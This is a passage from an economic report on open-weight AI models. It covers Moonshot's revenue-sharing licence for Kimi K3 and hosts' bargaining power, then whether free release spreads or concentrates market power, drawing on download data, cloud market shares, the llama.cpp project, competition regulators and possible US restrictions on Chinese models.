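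Moonshot, though, would do almost as well as if it had made the sale itself. If its costs were the same as the cloud's, it would keep $40 from a direct sale, but it would have to get the machines first. It would receive $30 from the cloud without buying any. Wallstreetcn estimates that if other companies sold $1 billion of Kimi a year, Moonshot would earn $200 million from a 20% share or $300 million from a 30% share.

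The licence also creates a sudden cost for a growing host. A host that sold only K3 and had the same costs as the cloud would keep $8 million of its first $20 million in sales. If it then had to pay Moonshot 30% of all its sales, it would need $80 million in sales to keep $8 million again. Smaller hosts may get better terms, since 30% is reportedly the most that Moonshot has asked of large customers.

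At K3's launch prices, a busy host could probably afford a 30% revenue share. Based on the costs in Kummer's test, a host that charged Moonshot's price for one of the insurer's letters would break even at 21% utilisation without the share and at 31% with it. K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3, so it should cost about as much to run, but it sells for less. The revenue share would raise its break-even utilisation from 32% to 46%.

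### What limits Moonshot's share

A host that doesn't want to pay Moonshot can sell another model. Chinese developers alone offer several, on very different terms, according to Wallstreetcn.

| Model or developer | Condition for large hosts |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None |
| Tencent's Hy4 preview and StepFun's Step 3.7 Flash | None |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | A safety review by Zhipu, if the host's group takes in more than $10 billion in 12 months |
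| MiniMax | Written permission above a certain revenue |
| Alibaba's new Qwen licence | A separate commercial licence, also required of large sellers of coding and office assistants |
| Kimi K3 | An agreement with Moonshot, if the host's group takes in more than $20 million in 12 months |

The bargaining formula from the previous section shows how much these alternatives could matter. In the example above, $40 of every $100 in sales remains after the cloud has paid for the machines. Suppose that without a deal, the cloud would make nothing from these customers, while Moonshot could make $20 through other hosts. The cloud then gets $10 and Moonshot gets $30, or 30% of sales. If a rival publishes an equally good model under the MIT licence, the cloud could make $15 by selling that model instead. Moonshot's income from other hosts would fall to $5, because those hosts could also sell the rival's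 model, and its share of sales under a deal with the cloud would drop to 15%.

Amazon can also offer its own model, Ergo, which costs customers 0.85 cents for one of the insurer's letters. At Kummer's costs, a host that paid Moonshot 30% would have to charge at least 1.06 cents for the same letter with K3.1 Pro, even on a full server. Kimi can still earn more on work where it gets better results.

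Moonshot can restore its bargaining position by releasing a better model. Franzen reports that K3 scored 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and that K3.1 Pro scored 67% three months later. With models improving that fast, an agreement that covered only K3 would quickly lose its value. Wallstreetcn therefore treats 30% as the most a developer can ask while its model is ahead, and doubts that hosts would pay it for long.

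Moonshot can't see how many tokens AWS sells, because AWS runs models in accounts that the models' developers can't access. Moonshot has to either trust AWS's records or pay an auditor to check them without reading customers' text.

Even with an accurate token count, Moonshot and AWS could disagree about how much revenue the tokens brought in. Suppose the insurer gets a 20% discount on everything it buys from AWS, including K3 tokens with a list price of $100,000. Moonshot's 30% share would be $30,000 at the list price and $24,000 after the discount. AWS might also give the tokens away to win a large database contract, and 30% of the token revenue would then be zero. Moonshot could avoid this problem by charging a fixed fee per token. Both Chinese reports say Amazon's payments depend on how much customers use the model, which could mean such a fee.

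If courts decide that copyright doesn't cover weights, a host may not need Moonshot's permission to run the model. Moonshot would then have to show that the host had accepted the licence as a contract, which could be difficult because anyone can download the weights without signing anything. The licence also doesn't specify which country's law applies or give Moonshot a right to inspect a host's records.

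Moonshot could easily spot a host that advertised K3 without an agreement. It would have more trouble with one that trained K3 further and sold the result under another name. The licence covers such derivatives, but Moonshot would have to prove that the model came from K3.

Hosts may have reasons to sign even if Moonshot would struggle in court. Modal worked with Moonshot and vLLM to offer K3 on the day the weights came out, when demand was high. A host that ignored the licence couldn't expect the same help with the next model. A large cloud would also rather not have its customers worry about a lawsuit.

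A direct agreement can give Moonshot things other than money. Databricks offers Kimi to its customers but forbids them to use the models or their outputs to build competing ones. The public K3 licence has no such rule, so a company that downloads the weights can do more with them than one that rents the model from Databricks.

Hosts that sign with Moonshot also take on a political risk that they could avoid with a permissive licence. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that American courts might treat downloading an open model as an exchange of information, which the government has less power to block. Interconnected points out that a contract with a Chinese company is much easier to restrict. The Commerce Department could block it as a transaction with a foreign adversary, or the government could put Moonshot on a sanctions list. US officials already accuse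 Moonshot of copying Claude, which it denies. If sanctions made payments to Moonshot illegal, an American host could have customers who depended on K3 but no lawful way to renew its agreement. A host that expects this has a reason to offer Moonshot less.

Moonshot can't easily refuse a low offer, because it needs hosts at least as much as they need K3. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected. When K3 attracted customers, Moonshot ran out of machines within days. Many large companies buy models only through their existing cloud provider, and some won't send their data to a Chinese company. Moonshot would earn nothing from those customers without a host, so even a 10% share of what they spend would be a gain.

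## Does free release spread market power or concentrate it?

A company has market power if it can keep its prices well above cost without losing most of its customers. Moonshot could have been the only company selling Kimi K3 if it had kept the weights private, but more than ten companies were selling the model within weeks of its release. Those hosts compete for customers, but they all need accelerators, and many rent them from larger clouds. Publishing weights could therefore reduce the market power of companies that train models and increase that of companies that own accelerators.

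### The argument that open weights spread power

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers hosted on Microsoft's website. The letter argues that a business can enter the market with much less money if it can download a strong model instead of training one. More companies would then adapt and sell models, so developers, clouds, chipmakers and application companies would have to compete harder. Customers would also be less likely to get locked into one provider, because they could move a model to wherever they want to run it.

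The letter had 25 signatories at first. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). By August, more than 250 organisations had signed, including Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic. Many of the signatories sell things people need to run models.

| Business | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Groq |
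| Servers | Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo |
| Rented machines or hosted models | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave, Nebius, Together AI, Fireworks, Baseten |
| Applications | Notion, Replit, Zendesk |

All these companies gain when models are cheap, as the complement argument predicts, but their interests differ more on competition in computing. Nvidia gains when model developers undercut each other and loses when other chipmakers undercut it, while AMD and Replit would both like Nvidia to face more competition. Nvidia's signature is therefore good evidence that it expects free models to sell chips, but not that free models will make the chip market more competitive.

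Mozilla, Hugging Face, Vercel and Databricks, which publish much of the data on open models, signed the letter too.

### The argument that free models help whoever owns the machines

In a 2024 article in *Nature*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that "open" AI systems are in practice closed. According to the summary in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026), even the most open model doesn't let outsiders take a meaningful part in AI while a few firms control the machines for training and running models. A free model removes one cost of offering an AI service, so demand for the service grows, and the money goes to the owners of whatever is still scarce, such as those machines.

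The invented figures from the section on cloud providers illustrate how this could happen. When a customer spent $100 on an open model through a specialist host, the host paid $85 to the cloud that owned the machines. Ten such hosts could compete fiercely and still all depend on one cloud.

But closed models also bring the clouds money. Anthropic keeps its weights private and owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. So critics of free release have to show that the clouds would be weaker if developers had kept their open models closed, not just that clouds are powerful and that open models run on them.

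Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, criticizes the leading firms' power but expects other companies to learn from what those firms publish. He thinks this openness is likely to last because the firms publish to compete for technological leadership.

### Who controls llama.cpp?

Customers can avoid cloud providers by running a model on their own computers, and many do this with a free program called llama.cpp. Georgi Gerganov, a programmer, started it in March 2023 to run Meta's first Llama model without an expensive Nvidia accelerator. It can store each weight in four bits, so a model with 7 billion weights fits in an ordinary computer's memory. Popular applications such as Ollama and LM Studio depend on it.

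To find out who controls this software, Lee and colleagues sorted the 7,681 changes that the project had accepted by March 2026 according to the part of the program they affected, and identified the contributors' employers where they could. They also read company announcements and developers' discussions. Individual contributors wrote about 65% of the changes in the earliest months and about 30% by 2026, as companies and the project's core team took over more of the work.

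Hardware companies worked hard to make llama.cpp run well on their own products. One part of it uses Vulkan, a common standard that lets the same code run on different makers' graphics chips. Nvidia's engineers wrote almost none of the Vulkan changes before late 2024 and about half of them by 2026. One of their additions uses a feature found only on Nvidia's chips, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all chips could follow.

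Model developers contributed much less. For the typical model family, the company that owned the model contributed no changes, so the core team and volunteers had to make the model work with the program. In February 2026 Hugging Face hired Gerganov and his core team. The code is still free under the MIT licence, but Hugging Face now employs the people who maintain it and runs the site from which most users download models. The company also wrote the tool that converts models into the program's format.

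Lee and colleagues conclude that llama.cpp lets more people run models but gives Hugging Face and the hardware companies more control over which models are easy to run. They attribute Hugging Face's position partly to its neutrality, since Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel and AMD had all invested in it. Hugging Face had reportedly refused $500 million from Nvidia to avoid one dominant investor. In September 2026, however, it agreed to sell itself to Nvidia. If the sale goes through, Nvidia will employ the people who decide whether to accept AMD's and Intel's changes to llama.cpp.

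That would give Nvidia influence, but not complete control. Its competitors could copy the code and continue developing it without Nvidia, as AWS and Google did with Redis. Counting changes also measures how much work each company did, and a company can contribute many changes without having much say in a project's decisions.

Some of the study's figures suggest that chipmakers' market power is more evenly spread on people's own computers than in data centres. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia takes 80–90% of the revenue from AI accelerators. The llama.cpp project offers separate versions for hardware from Nvidia, Apple, Huawei, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, and the Nvidia version accounts for about half of their combined downloads. Revenue and downloads are very different measures, but companies that sell few chips to data centres clearly have users among people who run models on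 their own computers.

### What evidence would settle the question?

Both sides can accept that free release creates competition among developers. They disagree about what happens to the companies that own the machines.

| What to measure | If open weights spread power | If they mainly help machine owners |
|---|---|---|
| Whose models people use | New developers gain share | New developers may gain share too |
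| Who sells computing | New companies take share from the largest clouds | The largest clouds keep or increase their share |
| Price of running a model | Falls close to cost once there are enough machines | Stays well above cost even then |
| Moving to another cloud | Customers can move their models and data cheaply | Customers can move the model but not what surrounds it |

High rents can result from a shortage as well as from market power. AWS's list price for renting eight B300 accelerators is almost eight times what SemiAnalysis estimates they cost a large cloud to own and run, although accelerators were in short supply in 2026. If rents fall when new data centres open, the shortage was the main cause, but if they stay high, market power becomes a better explanation.

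A full test would also compare the market with what it would have been without free models. Nobody can observe that alternative, so most of the available evidence is about changes over time.

### Who supplies open-weight models?

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues' study of Hugging Face downloads is the most detailed record of who supplies open models, covering 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. To compare market share, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, because automatic software keeps fetching old models that people no longer use. For example, vLLM's test system repeatedly downloads a small model called OPT-125M.

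Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion then attracted thousands of hobbyists, who published their own adapted versions. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. The share going to companies of all kinds fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025.

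In 2025 downloads began to concentrate again, around Chinese developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together received 14% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. China's total share was 17.1% and America's was 15.8%. More than half of the downloads were of models made by individuals or online groups that Longpre and colleagues did not assign to a country, so China's lead applies only to downloads of models whose makers were assigned to one.

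The most downloaded publisher that year was lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads. It repackages other developers' models so that they run easily on personal computers. The researchers credited downloads of these versions to the original developer in some calculations, but not in the ranking of publishers, where a download of a repackaged Qwen model counts toward lmstudio-community rather than Alibaba. The ranking may therefore make the supply of models look more spread out than it is.

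These figures support the claim that free release lets new developers reach users. DeepSeek went from unknown to one of the largest suppliers without a sales force abroad. The figures can't show whether customers got cheaper or better service as a result.

Downloads don't measure use either. A host may download Kimi K3 once, copy the files to a hundred servers and produce billions of tokens a day for thousands of customers. This data would count that as one download, but would count five for a student who downloads five small models and never runs them.

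Downloads don't measure revenue either. The host earns money from its single download, Moonshot gets a share only if the two have an agreement, and the student pays nobody. Also, half of all downloads in 2025 were of models with 406 million weights or fewer, thousands of times smaller than K3. Many of them classify text or generate images, so they don't compete with K3.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that downloads are only a proxy for use, but they consider them more reliable than OpenRouter's token counts. OpenRouter offers a limited choice of models, and its figures favour models that customers can't easily rent elsewhere. But it records what people actually ran. Mozilla reports that eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Tokens and downloads both show that Chinese companies have become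 major suppliers of open models, though the two measures give different estimates of how large those suppliers are.

### Who sells the computing?

Synergy Research Group tracks what businesses spend on cloud infrastructure. The table uses the firm's figures for the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, taken from its *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) and Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
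|---|---|---|
| AWS | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Total spending | $107 billion | $168 billion |

The combined share of AWS, Microsoft and Google rose from 61% in 2023 to 63% in 2025, then fell to about 61% in 2026. These two-point changes are small, and may come partly from rounding. The three companies' sales grew by about half in the last year, from roughly $67 billion to $102 billion.

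Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which Longpre and colleagues also use for downloads. It is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 1, and ten equal companies score 0.1. Together, the five clouds in the table contributed 0.144 to the score in 2025 and 0.133 in 2026. Smaller companies add very little, so the 2026 market was about as concentrated as one with seven equal companies, and slightly less concentrated than a year earlier.

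This conflicts with the simple claim that free models make the largest clouds ever more dominant, but it's only weak evidence that free models opened up the market. Google, already one of the three largest clouds, gained the most share. Haranas reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, entered the top ten for the first time with 3%, as did Anthropic, with 2%. Anthropic got there by selling closed models, and it rents much of its computing from the companies ranked above it. CoreWeave also has 2%. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some of them to merge.

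Cloud market shares cover databases, storage and ordinary computers as well as AI. A company could dominate the hosting of open models with little effect on its overall share, or host none and still rank near the top. Nobody has published market shares for hosting open models alone.

### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities have focused on cloud companies rather than the release of weights. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on partnerships between AI developers and large cloud companies, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI. Lee and colleagues cite it as one of two FTC reports that documented dependence on cloud companies for computing. The FTC can require companies to provide information for such a study, but the study doesn't change what they are allowed to do.

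Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating the cloud market in October 2023. Amazon and Microsoft each had around 30–40% of it, and Google had 5–10%, according to ARY News' *Microsoft faces second major UK investigation*. The investigation ended in July 2025 with a recommendation that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services (CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*). This status would let the CMA write rules for a specific company.

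The CMA chose a milder approach. On 31 March 2026 it accepted commitments from Amazon and Microsoft to reduce the exit fees they charge customers for moving data out, and to make their services work better with other clouds. Tech Policy Press points out that these commitments aren't binding. The CMA also decided to investigate Microsoft's business software, but opened no investigation into Amazon. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October the CMA found both companies had cut their fees but should do more.

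Lower exit fees would help a customer that wants to move its whole archive. If the insurer keeps 500 terabytes of claims files on AWS and the exit fee is five cents per gigabyte, moving them would cost $25,000. Moving Kimi K3's weights would cost only $78, and the insurer could avoid that fee by downloading them again from Hugging Face. It could also leave the archive on AWS and send only the text of each letter to another host. A letter of 4,000 tokens is about 16 kilobytes, so the fee for 100,000 letters would be about eight cents.

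Exit fees therefore do little to stop a customer from renting a model elsewhere. Spending commitments, security approvals and discounts on other services are bigger obstacles. In October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. It may act on bundling, where a company sells several products together (Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft*), but the proposal concerns Microsoft's software, not hosted models. The CMA published responses on 2 December and plans to decide in 2027 (EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026)). Its plans for possible further work include cloud licensing and AI features.

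Lee and colleagues would like regulators to look at the software for running models as well. They suggest that the FTC study how far users depend on Hugging Face's formats and default settings, and that governments help pay to maintain programs like llama.cpp. They also propose requiring developers of large open models to supply code that works on at least one type of hardware other than Nvidia's. This requirement would move work from volunteers to the companies that release the models. It would also make release more expensive, so a developer with little to gain might keep its weights private. A rule meant to make models more open could then have the opposite effect, as with Xu and colleagues' "openness trap".

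### The risk of restrictions on Chinese models

American hosts depend heavily on Chinese models, which makes them vulnerable to US government decisions. In July 2026, the month Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House accused China of stealing from Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. US officials also accused Moonshot of copying Claude, which Moonshot denies.

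A ban on Chinese models was under discussion in Washington when the open letter appeared. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang shared the letter in his first post on X and argued against a ban. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, told Fortune that a ban would set an awful precedent.

The letter itself does not mention China. Its signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and not to treat distillation in general as theft. They accept that unlawful copying of closed models is a legitimate concern, but want the government to address it with targeted legal and commercial measures.

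The effect of any restriction on hosts would depend heavily on its form. If sanctions on Moonshot forced a host to stop selling Kimi, the host could probably still offer DeepSeek V4 Pro under its MIT licence, but a ban on all Chinese models would remove both.

If sanctions stopped hosts from selling Kimi, customers who rent it would lose access, while an insurer with the weights on its own server might be able to keep using them. Having the weights wouldn't help if the government banned the use of Chinese models.

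In September Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Amazon added K3 to Bedrock that month, and Microsoft later offered K3.1 Pro through Fireworks, so large American companies evidently thought the risk was worth taking. But the government could reconsider a ban, especially if it finds stronger evidence of copying or if a Chinese model takes the lead.

A ban on Chinese models would probably concentrate the supply of open models. US companies spend 89% of their open-model budgets on Chinese models, according to Menlo Ventures' survey. A host whose sales matched that split would have to replace 89% of its open-model revenue. Many of the strongest alternatives come from Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI. Amazon and Nvidia also sell the computing that hosts need, so hosts could end up depending on the same companies for both models and computing.
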